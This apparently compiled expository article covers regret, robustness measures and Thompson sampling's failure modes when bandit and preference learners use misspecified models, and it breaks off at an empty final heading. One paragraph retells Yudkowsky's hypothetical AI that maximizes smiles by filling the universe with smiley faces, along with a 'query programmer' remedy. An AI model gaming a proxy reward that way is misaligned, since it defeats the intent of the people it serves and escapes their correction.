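# Robustness of gradient-based learners to model misspecification in preference and bandit problems

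## Learning online from rewards or comparisons when the model is wrong

An online learner makes a long series of choices, such as which advertisement to show or how to order search results, and sees how each one turned out before making the next. Many such learners rely on a model, a formula with adjustable numbers that describes how the feedback arises, and the formula is rarely exactly right. A common claim in machine learning is that learners that follow gradients (taking small steps in the direction in which some quantity rises fastest) lose performance gradually when the model is wrong, whereas learners that update a probability distribution over models by Bayes' rule can fail outright. Whether that is true depends a good deal on which quantity the gradient is taken of and on what else the learner assumes.

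### Rewards, regret and exploration

The simplest setting is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and sees the reward of only the chosen one. Researchers call the actions arms, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Multi-armed Bandits*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives the example of a doctor choosing between experimental treatments for a series of seriously ill patients. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) uses a website choosing which of several banner ads to show, where the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. In both cases, the learner doesn't find out what another choice would have done for the same person.

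Regret is the total reward a learner loses compared with always taking the best action, or with using the best action or policy in a stated class. Suppose one ad draws a click from 6 visitors in 100 and another from 4. The difference in mean reward, called the gap, is 0.02, so a learner that shows the weaker ad to 1,000 visitors has a regret of 20 clicks. If it settles on the weaker ad for good, its regret is linear, growing by two clicks per hundred visitors. Regret is sublinear when the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

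To avoid linear regret, the learner has to explore, which means sometimes trying an arm that does not look best so far. A greedy learner, which always takes the arm with the highest estimate, can go wrong very early. Suppose three arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Russo and colleagues point out that if the learner happens to try the worst arm first and gets the reward twice, it will keep choosing that arm, because its estimates for the untried arms stay at 0.5. Sutton and Barto ran a greedy learner on 2,000 randomly generated problems with ten arms, and it found the best arm in only about a third of them.

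A learner can keep a separate tally for each of three ads, but it cannot do so for a great many actions. A reward model instead predicts the reward of every action from a smaller set of shared numbers. One example from the tutorial is a commuter looking for the fastest route to work. The number of routes grows rapidly with the size of the map, but a model with one average travel time per road can predict the time of a route the commuter has never taken. This requires an assumption about how the roads combine. The tutorial's simple version treats delays on different roads as independent, though its text notes that neighboring roads tend to jam together.

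### Comparisons instead of rewards

Often the learner can't observe a numerical reward. Clicks on search results are a poor measure of quality because people click on whatever is near the top. *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue and Joachims, 2009) therefore proposed learning from comparisons, by mixing the results of two ranking formulas into one list and seeing whose results get more clicks. A dueling bandit is a bandit problem in which the learner chooses two options and observes which one wins. Its regret counts both options. If the best formula would beat one of the pair 70% of the time and the other 60% of the time, the regret for that round is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, the sum of the amounts by which those probabilities exceed one half. (Some papers halve the sum.) Regret is zero only when the learner compares the best option with itself.

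A preference model gives the probability that each option wins a comparison. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the field. One large family of preference models gives each option a hidden utility and uses a link function to turn the difference between two utilities into a probability of winning. A difference of zero gives one half, and swapping the two options turns a probability p into 1 − p. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve as its link, so a beats b with probability 1/(1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b))). If a's utility is higher by 1, a wins about 73% of the time. The linear link takes utilities between 0 and 1 and gives a winning probability of (1 + u(a) − u(b))/2, so a difference of 0.4 gives 0.7.

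### Two learners and one reward

A posterior learner stores a probability distribution over models, updates it by Bayes' rule and uses it to choose actions. Thompson sampling is a posterior learner that draws one model from this distribution and takes the best action under that model. When rewards are 0 or 1, it needs only two counts per arm. Both start at 1 if every success rate is equally likely beforehand, and the learner adds 1 to the first after a success or to the second after a failure. The two counts define a beta distribution over the arm's possible success rates that narrows as the counts grow.

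Thompson sampling explores by drawing from the posterior, so it picks each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. Russo and colleagues illustrate this with a learner that has tried two arms a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and a third arm five times, with two successes. A greedy learner would stay with the first arm. Thompson sampling picks the three arms with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, so it keeps trying the third arm, which has little data, and almost never tries the second, which is almost certainly worse than the first.

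A policy gradient learner adjusts its action probabilities along an estimate of the gradient of expected reward. The standard version stores one score per arm and uses a softmax policy, in which each arm's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. In the update given by *Small steps no more* (2025), after a reward R, the chosen arm's score rises by the step size times (1 − its probability) times R, and every other arm's score falls by the step size times that arm's own probability times R. The learner computes no posterior or uncertainty bonus and explores only by sampling from its own policy. The factor (1 − probability) shrinks the updates as the chosen arm's probability approaches 1.

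Suppose a learner starts with no preference between two arms and gets a reward of 1 when it first tries arm 1. With a step size of 0.1, policy gradient raises arm 1's score by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and lowers arm 2's score by the same amount. The scores now differ by 0.1, so the probability of choosing arm 1 rises from 0.500 to 1/(1 + e^−0.1), about 0.525. Thompson sampling starts with a flat distribution over each arm's success rate. After the success, the distribution over arm 1's success rate x has density 2x, while arm 2's distribution stays flat. A draw from arm 2's distribution falls below x with probability x, so the chance that arm 1 has the higher draw is the average of x under the new density, which is 2/3.

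| What has happened | Policy gradient, step 0.1: probability of arm 1 | Thompson sampling: probability of arm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Arm 1 paid 1 | 0.525 | 0.667 |
| Arm 1 paid 0 | 0.500 | 0.333 |
| Arm 1 paid 1 ten times, arm 2 untried | 0.69 | 0.92 |

The slower column reflects the policy gradient learner's step size rather than caution. With a step size of 1, the first reward would raise its probability of choosing the rewarded arm to 0.73, past Thompson sampling. In the row for a reward of 0, the learner doesn't change because it has no baseline (a reference level to subtract from each reward). For the same reason, any positive reward makes the chosen arm more likely to be chosen again, even if it is a bad one. The better arm becomes more likely only on average, because the updates average out to a step along the true gradient.

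The figure of 2/3 is both the probability of choosing arm 1 and the inferred probability that arm 1 is the better arm, given flat priors and payments at a fixed rate. If those assumptions are false, the inference is unsound, but the learner still uses it to choose arms. The figure of 0.525 is just the policy's probability of choosing arm 1 after an update from one reward, and is not an estimate of anything.

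### When no model in the class is true

Misspecification means that the true process generating rewards or preferences is not in the learner's model class. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) defines a model as misspecified if no setting of its parameters gives the true reward distribution for every action. Under this definition, a model is misspecified even if it is wrong about only one action, or if it gets every average right but the spread wrong. If some member of the class is exactly true, the problem is called realizable. Thompson sampling with separate counts for each arm is realizable as long as every arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 at a fixed rate. Misspecification can arise when the rates drift, or when the learner assumes a structure that links the arms.

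For rewards, suppose a shop can charge any whole-dollar price from $1 to $9 and sells 10 − p units a day at a price of p dollars. Its daily revenue at those prices is $9, $16, $21, $24, $25, $24, $21, $16 and $9, so the best price is $5. Now suppose the shop models revenue as a straight line in price. Unless the line is flat, its highest predicted revenue is always at $1 or $9, which are the two worst prices.

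In a preference problem, suppose three options have utilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the true link is linear. The top option beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the bottom 70% of the time, and the top beats the bottom 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model that matches both 70% figures must give the top option an 84.5% chance of beating the bottom one, because odds multiply under the logistic curve (7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9). No three scores can therefore reproduce all three probabilities. The fitted order is still correct, whereas the shop's straight line gets the best action wrong, so a misspecified model does not always mislead about which action is best.

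Misspecified preference models seem to be normal. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight datasets of real contests, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two language models gave the better answer. A likelihood ratio test rejected the model on all eight.

Learning online makes the problem of a wrong model worse, because the learner's choices decide which data it sees. If someone else gathers the data in a fixed way, a wrong model at least has one best fit, and more data brings the learner closer to it. The shop's best fit depends on which prices it has tried. If it has tried only $1, $2 and $3, it sees revenue of 9, 16 and 21, fits a line that climbs by 6 per dollar, and forecasts revenue of about 57 at $9, where the true revenue is 9. If it has tried only $7, $8 and $9, it fits a line that falls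 by 6 per dollar and forecasts about 57 at $1. If it had tried all nine prices equally often, the line would be flat. The fitted line then determines the next price the shop tries.

Dai and colleagues study this loop for Thompson sampling, using a firm with two demand models that disagree about whether a high or a low price earns more. If sales at each model's favored price fit that model better than its rival, the firm eventually settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. If they fit the rival better, the firm switches between the two prices forever. Exploration does not prevent either outcome, because Thompson sampling explores only to the extent that the posterior is uncertain, and the posterior is computed from the wrong models.

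Comparisons have the same problem in a milder form. In the three-option example, a Bradley–Terry learner will put the top and bottom scores about 1.7 apart if it mostly compares neighbors, and about 2.2 apart if it mostly compares top with bottom. A policy gradient learner has no demand model to get wrong, but it is still partly subject to the loop because it also learns nothing about an arm that it has stopped choosing.

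### Three uses of gradients

People who call a method "gradient-based" may mean any of three things, and a wrong model enters each at a different place.

A policy gradient learner updates on the rewards it observes and does not predict rewards, so it has no reward model that could be wrong. It may still assume structure. When there are too many actions to give each its own score, the learner computes scores from a few features of the actions, so it cannot represent some policies. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2025) finds that convergence in this setting depends more on whether the features can preserve the order of the rewards than on how closely they can fit them.

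A learner can also follow the outcomes of comparisons, as in Yue and Joachims' Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent. The learner compares its current setting, such as the weights in a ranking formula, with one a short distance away in a random direction. If the new setting wins, the learner takes a step in that direction, and otherwise it stays put. If there is a single weight, and a small increase wins 60% of its comparisons while a small decrease wins 40%, then half the trials are increases and the average move is 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4, or a tenth of a step upwards. On average, the learner therefore follows a gradient using only wins and losses. The algorithm doesn't compute a link function, but the proof that it works assumes a symmetric link and a utility with a single peak.

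The remaining use of gradient steps is to fit a reward or preference model by maximizing the likelihood of the observed data. Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are fitted this way. Before each game, the system predicts each player's chance of winning from the difference in ratings. After the game, it raises the winner's rating by the step size times one minus the winner's predicted probability, and lowers the loser's rating by the same amount. Tang and colleagues show that this is gradient descent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, one game at a time. For example, if two players both start at 0 on the logistic scale and the step size is 0.1, one game moves the winner to 0.05 and the loser to −0.05. The predicted chance that the same player wins again is then 0.525.

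This 0.525 equals the policy gradient learner's number because both updates pass a difference of 0.1 through the same curve. But here it is a forecast, and it is only as good as the Bradley–Terry model behind it. Even when that model is misspecified, Elo's average prediction loss is guaranteed to approach that of the best fixed set of Bradley–Terry ratings chosen in hindsight. If even those ratings predict badly, so will Elo. A posterior learner that uses the same Bradley–Terry model has the same wrong link, and replacing Bayes' rule with gradient steps does not correct it. The claim about gradual loss therefore usually concerns learners that follow observed reward or the outcomes of comparisons, not those that fit a likelihood.

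### The claim in two forms

The clearest published version of this argument comes from reinforcement learning, where a choice also changes the situation that the learner faces next. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, write that the main practical reason to use policy gradient methods is that they optimize the quantity of interest directly and so do not depend on modeling assumptions. They write that the ability of model-based methods to cope with a wrong model is "far less evident". They also acknowledge that policy gradient methods search locally and explore too little. One common modeling error is to group together states that are not really alike. Their comparison of known results has a question mark for how well plain policy gradient methods tolerate this error when the learner always starts from the same place.

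A related claim appears in arguments over Bayesian statistics. In *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Steinhardt describes a bettor who watches many others bet on horses and is guaranteed to do nearly as well over time as the best of them, even if an adversary decides the races. The bettor doesn't need a true model because the guarantee is only relative to the best predictor in a given family. Two details complicate its use here. The bettor sees after each race how everyone's bet would have paid, while a bandit learner sees only the reward for the action it chose. Steinhardt also notes that when the penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the strategy that earns the guarantee is ordinary Bayesian updating. In a reply under the essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky treated Bayesianism as a background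 theory of knowledge rather than a toolbox, so any method that works should have a Bayesian explanation. On that view, an advantage for gradient learners would be a fact about particular algorithms and would not count against Bayes' rule itself.

The strong form of the claim covers every bandit and dueling bandit problem and every kind of modeling error. Under this claim, a learner that follows observed reward or comparison outcomes loses less and less reward as the error shrinks, with the loss approaching zero, while a posterior learner can suffer linear regret from an error of any size, and the use of gradients explains the difference.

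The weak form of the claim is that, in some problems, a policy gradient or comparison-following learner keeps most of its performance under a model error that leaves Thompson sampling stuck on a poor arm or switching between arms forever. This requires certain conditions, such as features that suit the problem and enough exploration, and the claim does not cover how often they hold. It also does not cover the cause of the advantage, which might be the gradient steps, the use of real rewards instead of forecasts, or simply weaker assumptions about how the arms are related.

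## What it means for a learner to be robust

A learner is robust if a wrong model does not harm it very much. Researchers measure that harm in different ways, and a learner can do well by one measure and badly by another. The claim that gradient methods lose performance gradually therefore has no definite meaning without specifying how to measure both the harm and the model's error.

### What a guarantee can promise

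The most direct standard is sublinear regret against the truly best action, even when the learner's model is wrong. The shop that models revenue as a straight line fails this standard because, whenever its line slopes, it earns $16 a day less than it would by charging $5.

A weaker guarantee compares the learner only with the best member of a restricted class. Suppose the shop's owner refuses to charge more than $3, and the shop keeps a separate average for each of the three remaining prices. It will settle on $3, so its regret against that class is sublinear. But $3 brings in $21 a day and $5 brings in $25, so the shop will keep earning $4 a day less than it would at $5.

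Comparing a learner with the class can be the harder test if the class contains policies that change over time. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 1 in odd-numbered rounds and the other gives a reward of 1 in even-numbered rounds. Either arm alone averages 0.5 a round, while alternating between them averages 1. A post on Chris Stucchio's blog, *adversarial bandit is not statistics problem*, uses "weak regret" for the shortfall against the best single arm and "regret" for the shortfall against the best sequence of choices. A learner that sticks to one arm here has no weak regret but gets only half the possible reward.

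Graceful degradation is a different standard, which requires the learner's long-run loss per round to shrink to zero as the error in its model does. A learner that meets it can still have linear regret. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification*, note that the usual bounds for linear reward models include a term proportional to εT, where ε is the model's largest error and T is the number of rounds. A learner that loses 0.01 per round because of an error of 0.01 loses 10,000 over a million rounds and fails the first standard because the losses never stop. It still degrades gracefully, since halving the error would halve the loss.

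Some papers build this rate into the definition of robustness. *An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) calls a learner "α-misspecification-robust" if the error adds regret of order α√d·εT, where d is the number of features, so a smaller α means a more robust learner. The rate also depends on what the learner maximizes. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), the objective is reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, and regret includes the penalty. The error then adds a loss of order ε² per round, and ε² is only 0.0001 when ε is 0.01. This improvement comes from the objective, not from the use of gradients.

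Some simple learners do not degrade gracefully. Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the learner tries each arm 100 times and then keeps the one with more successes. It would normally count about 60 successes for the better arm and 40 for the other. If someone turns 30 of the better arm's successes into failures, the counts become about 30 and 40, and the learner drops the better arm permanently. Over a million rounds, those 30 altered rewards reduce its total reward by about 200,000.

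In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) designed a learner to avoid this. Their motivating example was click fraud, in which a bot might repeatedly make searches that bring up a rival's ad and never click on it. Their algorithm, which does not use gradients, runs several copies of an elimination procedure in parallel. It selects the slower copies only rarely, so they receive few of the altered rewards, and it lets them override the faster ones. A copy selected in one round in a hundred would receive, on average, 0.3 of the 30 altered rewards. Regret grows in proportion to the total alteration, up to logarithmic factors.

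The remaining standard is a guarantee that assumes no reward model. In the adversarial bandit problem, an opponent who knows the learner's algorithm sets each round's rewards before the learner draws its arm. The best-known algorithm for this problem, EXP3, draws arms at random with weights based on past rewards. Its regret against the best single arm grows roughly like √T whatever the opponent does. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) calls this "a heavy price" for robustness, because learners that assume fixed reward distributions can have regret that grows like log T. At a million rounds, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14.

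A learner with no reward model does not get this guarantee automatically. Suppose a policy gradient learner with a step size of 1 and no baseline chooses between an arm that always gives a reward of 1 and an arm that always gives 0. After about 500 rounds, it puts 99.9% of its probability on the first arm. If the rewards then swap, it takes more than 1,100 rounds on average to return to even odds, because it rarely tries the arm that is now better. This delay grows in proportion to the number of rounds before the swap, so the learner's regret against the best single arm can be linear.

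### How wrong a model is

The usual measure of misspecification is the largest error over all actions. If the true means are (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and the model predicts (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the largest error is 0.4. This is very large on a scale from 0 to 1, but the model still ranks the first action highest, so a learner that acts on it loses nothing. If there are two actions with true means (0.70, 0.69) and the model predicts (0.69, 0.70), the largest error is only 0.01, but the learner picks the wrong action and loses 0.01 in every round.

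Liu and colleagues measure each error relative to the action's gap, which is how far its reward falls below the best action's. They require the error at every action to be at most ρ times that action's gap, for some ρ below 1. The model can be badly wrong about a very poor action, but it must be exactly right about the best one, whose gap is zero. Because ρ is below 1, no other action's predicted reward can reach that of the best action.

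The three-arm model does not meet this condition because its prediction for the best arm is off by 0.4. It does meet a weaker version from an earlier paper, *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023), which first shifts all the predictions by a constant so that the highest one equals the true maximum. Adding 0.4 turns the predictions into (0.9, 0.7, 0.6). The errors on the second and third arms are now 0.2 and 0.5, and their gaps are 0.4 and 0.8, so the ratios of error to gap are 0.5 and 0.625. No such shift makes the two-arm model meet the condition, because it has an error of 0.01 where the gap is zero.

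Another criterion is whether the model preserves the order of the actions, regardless of the sizes of its errors. Mei and colleagues define this to mean that one action has a higher predicted reward than another exactly when it has a higher true reward, and their convergence results for policy gradient depend partly on this condition. Finding the best action does not require preserving the whole order, as the second row below illustrates.

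| True means | Model | Largest error | Largest error relative to gap, after shifting | Order preserved? | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.625 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.5 | No | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.05, 0 | 0.45 | 1.125 | Yes | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.70 | 0.01 | No limit | No | 0.01 |

The model with the smallest maximum error is the only one that loses any reward. The model in the third row ranks the arms correctly but fails the gap condition, because it underestimates the middle arm's reward by more than that arm's gap. So neither condition implies the other.

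These measures describe a model whose error stays the same. Total corruption, which Lykouris and colleagues use, measures how much an adversary tampers with feedback. It is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in that round. The 30 altered rewards above have a total corruption of 30. On the same scale, a permanent error of 0.01 comes to 10,000 over a million rounds. A guarantee that works well against a burst of fraud may therefore be of little use against a small permanent error.

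### From a wrong prediction to a lost reward

If a learner acts on a fixed model whose largest error is ε, it loses at most 2ε per round. Write μ(a) for the true mean of action a and m(a) for the model's prediction. Let a* be the best action and b the action with the highest prediction. Then

μ(a*) ≤ m(a*) + ε ≤ m(b) + ε ≤ μ(b) + 2ε.

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because b has the highest prediction. The factor of 2 appears because the prediction can be too low for the best action and too high for another at the same time. For example, suppose two actions have true means of 0.700 and 0.681 and predictions of 0.690 and 0.691. Neither error exceeds 0.01, but the learner chooses the second action and loses 0.019.

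The same argument implies that the learner loses nothing as long as the error is less than half the gap between the best action and the next best. With a gap of 0.1, an error of 0.04 causes no loss, while an error of 0.06 can cause a loss of the full 0.1. The loss can therefore jump within a single problem, and it is gradual only in the sense that a small error can't cause a large loss.

All this assumes that the learner already has the model. An online learner has to fit one, and it may not find a good model even if its class contains one. Suppose a shop can put up a small or a large display and assumes that the large one earns ten times as much. Its model predicts a daily profit of θ for the small display and 10θ for the large one. The small display actually loses $1 a day, and the large one makes $10. Setting θ to 1 gives predictions of $1 and $10, so the class contains a model with an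 error of at most $2, and acting on that model would cost at most $4 a day.

But if the shop starts with the small display, it sees a loss of $1, sets θ to −1 and predicts that the large display would lose $10. It keeps the small one and forgoes $11 a day. More data from the small display only confirms the estimate. If the shop had tried each display for one day, a least-squares fit would have put θ at about 0.98, and it would have chosen the large one. The failure comes from a slightly wrong model combined with too little exploration.

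Fitting can also produce a very inaccurate model that still leads to the right choice. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, give an example in which the predictions for two arms are 3θ and θ, and the true means are 20 and 18. For every θ, at least one prediction is off by 8.5 or more, although the true means differ by only 2. A learner that has tried only the second arm sets θ to 18 and predicts 54 for the first arm, which is 34 too high, but it correctly picks the first arm. If it has tried only the first arm, θ is about 6.7, and any mixture of the two arms gives a value in between. The learner chooses correctly whatever data it gathers, because the first arm has the higher prediction for every positive θ.

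Banerjee and Gopalan call the set of problems with this property the robust observation region and prove sublinear regret there for some standard learners that fit linear models. The display problem lies outside it because the two possible starting points give θ values of −1 and 1, which favor different displays. The largest error can therefore overstate or understate how much misspecification harms a learner that fits a model.

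### A wrong signal

In all these examples, apart from any tampering, the learner observes the reward that its owner wants. In practice, the two often differ. Suppose a news site tests two headlines. Headline A gets clicks from 10% of visitors and headline B from 6%, but only 2% of the visitors who are shown A end up satisfied with the article, against 5% for B. A learner that keeps a separate tally for each headline models clicks correctly. It will settle on A with sublinear regret in clicks, and 3 fewer visitors in every hundred will be satisfied than if it had chosen B.

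A better update rule can help when the learner's model of the feedback is wrong, but not when the feedback signal itself is wrong. For example, a second site could have the same click rates as the first, but with 5% of visitors satisfied with A and 2% with B. Any algorithm that learns only from clicks, including policy gradient and Thompson sampling, behaves the same way on both sites. If it shows A to a fraction q of visitors, it loses 3q satisfied visitors per hundred on the first site and 3(1 − q) on the second. These losses add up to 3, so it loses 1.5 or more on at least one of the sites.

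*Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (2026) measures the two problems separately, with one number for the error in the assumed feedback and another for the error in the target. The paper gives a lower bound that applies to every policy in a certain two-action problem, even when the error in the target is zero. A correct description of the target is therefore not enough if the learner misinterprets the feedback about it.

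Eliezer Yudkowsky raised an extreme case of a wrong signal in his reply to Jacob Steinhardt's essay *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*. He imagined an AI that maximizes smiles. It does this by making people happy until it is powerful enough to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces instead. Yudkowsky doubted that a guarantee based on past behavior would help, and suggested an AI that learns what people want and asks its programmers when the answer is ambiguous. Steinhardt thought the case too vague to be a good test, but sketched an answer that gives the learner an extra action, "query programmer", with a small fixed penalty. Although the two disagreed about Bayesian statistics, both proposals get new information from outside the original signal. The news site could do the same by asking some readers whether they liked the article.

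### Worst-case guarantees or better models

Researchers have long disagreed about what to do when the model of the feedback is wrong. Some want methods whose guarantees hold even if no model in the class is true, while others want better models.

Steinhardt's 2014 essay argues for guarantees. He describes a Bayesian as assuming that the prior generated the data and, in return, doing at least as well as any other method. The alternative is to assume only that some model in the class has a small error, which guarantees doing almost as well as that model. In his horse-racing example, the average shortfall against the best of n other bettors is of order √(log n / T) after T races. If each bet can win or lose at most 1, the shortfall with a billion other bettors and 10,000 races is about 0.05 per race, ignoring constants.

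A commenter under the essay objected that this only moves the assumption elsewhere. If the class contains every possible sequence of bets, n grows exponentially with T, and the guaranteed shortfall never shrinks. A useful guarantee requires choosing a smaller class and hoping that it contains something good, which is much like choosing a prior. Steinhardt agreed that structural assumptions are necessary, but he saw an advantage in a guarantee that holds even if the truth is outside the class. That seems right, but the guarantee is still relative to the class, and the shop that never charges more than $3 has the same kind of guarantee.

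Another objection is that learners shouldn't be designed for the worst case. The post on Stucchio's blog argues that the adversarial bandit is a problem in game theory, not statistics. People may stop clicking on ads for a toy because it has gone out of fashion rather than to make the algorithm fail. If changes in taste aren't adversarial, a learner can try to model them, and may do better than one that guards against an adversary. In *beyond bayesians and frequentists*, an earlier and more balanced essay, Steinhardt accepted that Bayesian updating is the best approach when its assumptions hold and the computation is feasible.

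The usual Bayesian remedy for a wrong model is a richer class of models. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) describes three situations that statisticians distinguish. In the M-closed case, which bandit researchers call realizable, one of the candidate models is true. In the M-complete case, a true model exists but is not on the list. In the M-open case, the statistician knows that the truth is not on the list and cannot write it down. Authors do not fully agree on how to separate the last two cases. Outside the M-closed case, averaging over models by their posterior probabilities ends up favoring the single model that fits the data best by likelihood. That model need not recommend a good action, as in the example of the shop's straight line.

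A richer class can turn an M-open problem into an M-closed one. The shop with nine prices could replace its straight line with nine separate averages, and as long as demand stays the same, no wrong assumption about how prices are related could mislead it. But a richer class can require much more exploration. A commuter who faces 20 forks with two options each has more than a million routes and can't try them all. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) agrees that a better model would remove many of the difficulties, but warns that even some very complex models may be misspecified. Jewson also notes that more data generally doesn't help with misspecification, whereas it reduces the influence of a bad prior.

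A middle course is to keep the model but give its likelihood less weight. Jewson describes methods that raise the likelihood to a power w below 1. With w = 0.5, a hundred observations count as fifty. The best-fitting model stays the same, so this does not correct the error, but it keeps the posterior wider, which would make Thompson sampling explore for longer.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the statistician must go outside Bayes' rule, by comparing the fitted model with the data and expanding it where it fails. Bayes' rule is not enough because an idealized Bayesian agent can never come to believe something to which its prior gave no probability. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis does not easily solve this, because the agent would need to say how likely the data are under it. In a study of American voters, they first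 assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model fit poorly, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi.

This makes the Bayesian position considerably stronger than an appeal to the right prior alone, but an automated learner has no statistician looking at graphs unless someone builds in a substitute. Any check is also limited to the data the learner has chosen to collect. In the display problem, θ = −1 fits every recorded day perfectly, so the shop would find nothing wrong with its model until it put up a large display.

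## Proofs about posterior learners with a wrong model

The oldest result on this subject concerns data that someone else gathers in a fixed way. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that the posterior eventually concentrates on the models in the class that are closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If outcomes follow a distribution g and a model predicts a distribution f, then KL(g‖f) is the average of log(g/f) over outcomes from g. This is the average log-likelihood per observation that the model loses compared with the truth, and it is zero if the model is exactly right. For two normal distributions with variance 1, it is half the squared difference between their means. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a similar result for much richer classes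 and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

The model with the smallest divergence from the truth can still rank the wrong action highest, because divergence counts errors in every prediction, while the choice depends only on which prediction is highest. Suppose two arms have true means of 0.5 and 0.4, with normal noise of variance 1. Model A predicts 0.45 and 0.46, and model B predicts 0.9 and 0.1. If someone pulls each arm equally often, A's average divergence is about 0.0015 and B's is about 0.0625, so each observation raises the log-odds of A by about 0.06 on average. After a few hundred observations, the posterior puts nearly all its probability on A. A learner that acts on A then chooses the second arm and loses 0.1 per round on average, even though B's much less accurate predictions would have led it to the first arm.

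Berk also showed that the posterior may never settle if several models are equally close to the truth. For example, a coin may be fair while the only two models put the probability of heads at 1/4 and 3/4. Each head multiplies the odds of the second model by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds are around 3^100 to one in favor of one model. The favored model still switches infinitely often, so the posterior can put almost all its weight on one model after nearly every toss and never converge.

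### When the learner's choices produce the data

For an online learner, as for the shop with the straight line, the closest model depends on which actions the learner has been taking. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2014) builds this dependence into a definition. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each action the learner takes is optimal given its belief, and the belief puts all its probability on the models closest to the truth for the data that those actions generate.

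One of their examples is an instructor who praises good performances and criticizes bad ones. A student's successive performances are independent, but the instructor believes that each one equals the last plus an effect of the praise or criticism. Since a better performance usually follows a bad one by chance, the best-fitting belief is that criticism raises the next performance by about 0.8 standard deviations and praise lowers it by as much. An instructor who believes this will also criticize performances that were slightly above average, which changes the data and therefore the best-fitting belief. In equilibrium, the instructor's policy and belief no longer change each other.

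Esponda and Pouzo proved that if the behavior of Bayesian learners converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium, but their theorem does not guarantee convergence. They cite Yaw Nyarko's 1991 work on a monopolist with a wrong demand model, whose price never settles.

Dai and colleagues determine what happens to Thompson sampling when there are two arms and two models. Call the models ν and γ, and suppose that ν ranks arm 1 first and γ ranks arm 2 first. Let π be the posterior probability of ν and S its log-odds, log(π/(1 − π)). Each reward adds to S the log of the ratio between the likelihoods that ν and γ give it. If the true reward distribution of arm i is g(i), playing that arm changes S on average by

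Δ(i) = KL(g(i)‖γ(i)) − KL(g(i)‖ν(i)).

The drift Δ(i) is positive if ν fits arm i better and negative if γ does. Thompson sampling plays arm 1 with probability π, so the expected change in S each round is πΔ(1) + (1 − π)Δ(2). The signs of Δ(1) and Δ(2) determine the long-run outcome.

| Regime | Δ(1) | Δ(2) | Posterior | Average regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Positive | Negative | Settles on one model at random | Zero or the full gap |
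| Uniformly dominant | Same sign as Δ(2) | Same sign as Δ(1) | Settles on the model that fits both arms better | Zero or the full gap |
| Self-defeating | Negative | Positive | Never settles | The gap times the worse arm's share of rounds |

In the self-confirming regime, playing a model's top-ranked arm produces evidence for that model, so the learner plays the arm more often and gathers more of the same evidence. Chance outcomes early on determine which model the learner settles on. Both possible endpoints are Berk–Nash equilibria, and Dai and colleagues prove that the learner reaches each with positive probability.

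Under uniform dominance, chance does not affect the long-run outcome. Dai and colleagues list zero regret for this regime, which holds only if the winning model ranks the best arm first. It fails for models A and B above, where A fits both arms better, so Thompson sampling ends up playing the second arm and loses 0.1 per round forever.

In the self-defeating regime, playing a model's top-ranked arm produces evidence against that model. The posterior keeps moving, but the share of time it spends in any range of values approaches a fixed number. Because S has no long-run trend, its average drift is zero. If α is arm 1's share of rounds, then αΔ(1) + (1 − α)Δ(2) = 0, so the two drifts determine α.

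If both models rank the same arm first, the learner plays only that arm, even if it becomes certain of one model. If the other arm is better, the learner loses the full gap between the two arms every round.

### A monopolist with the wrong demand curve

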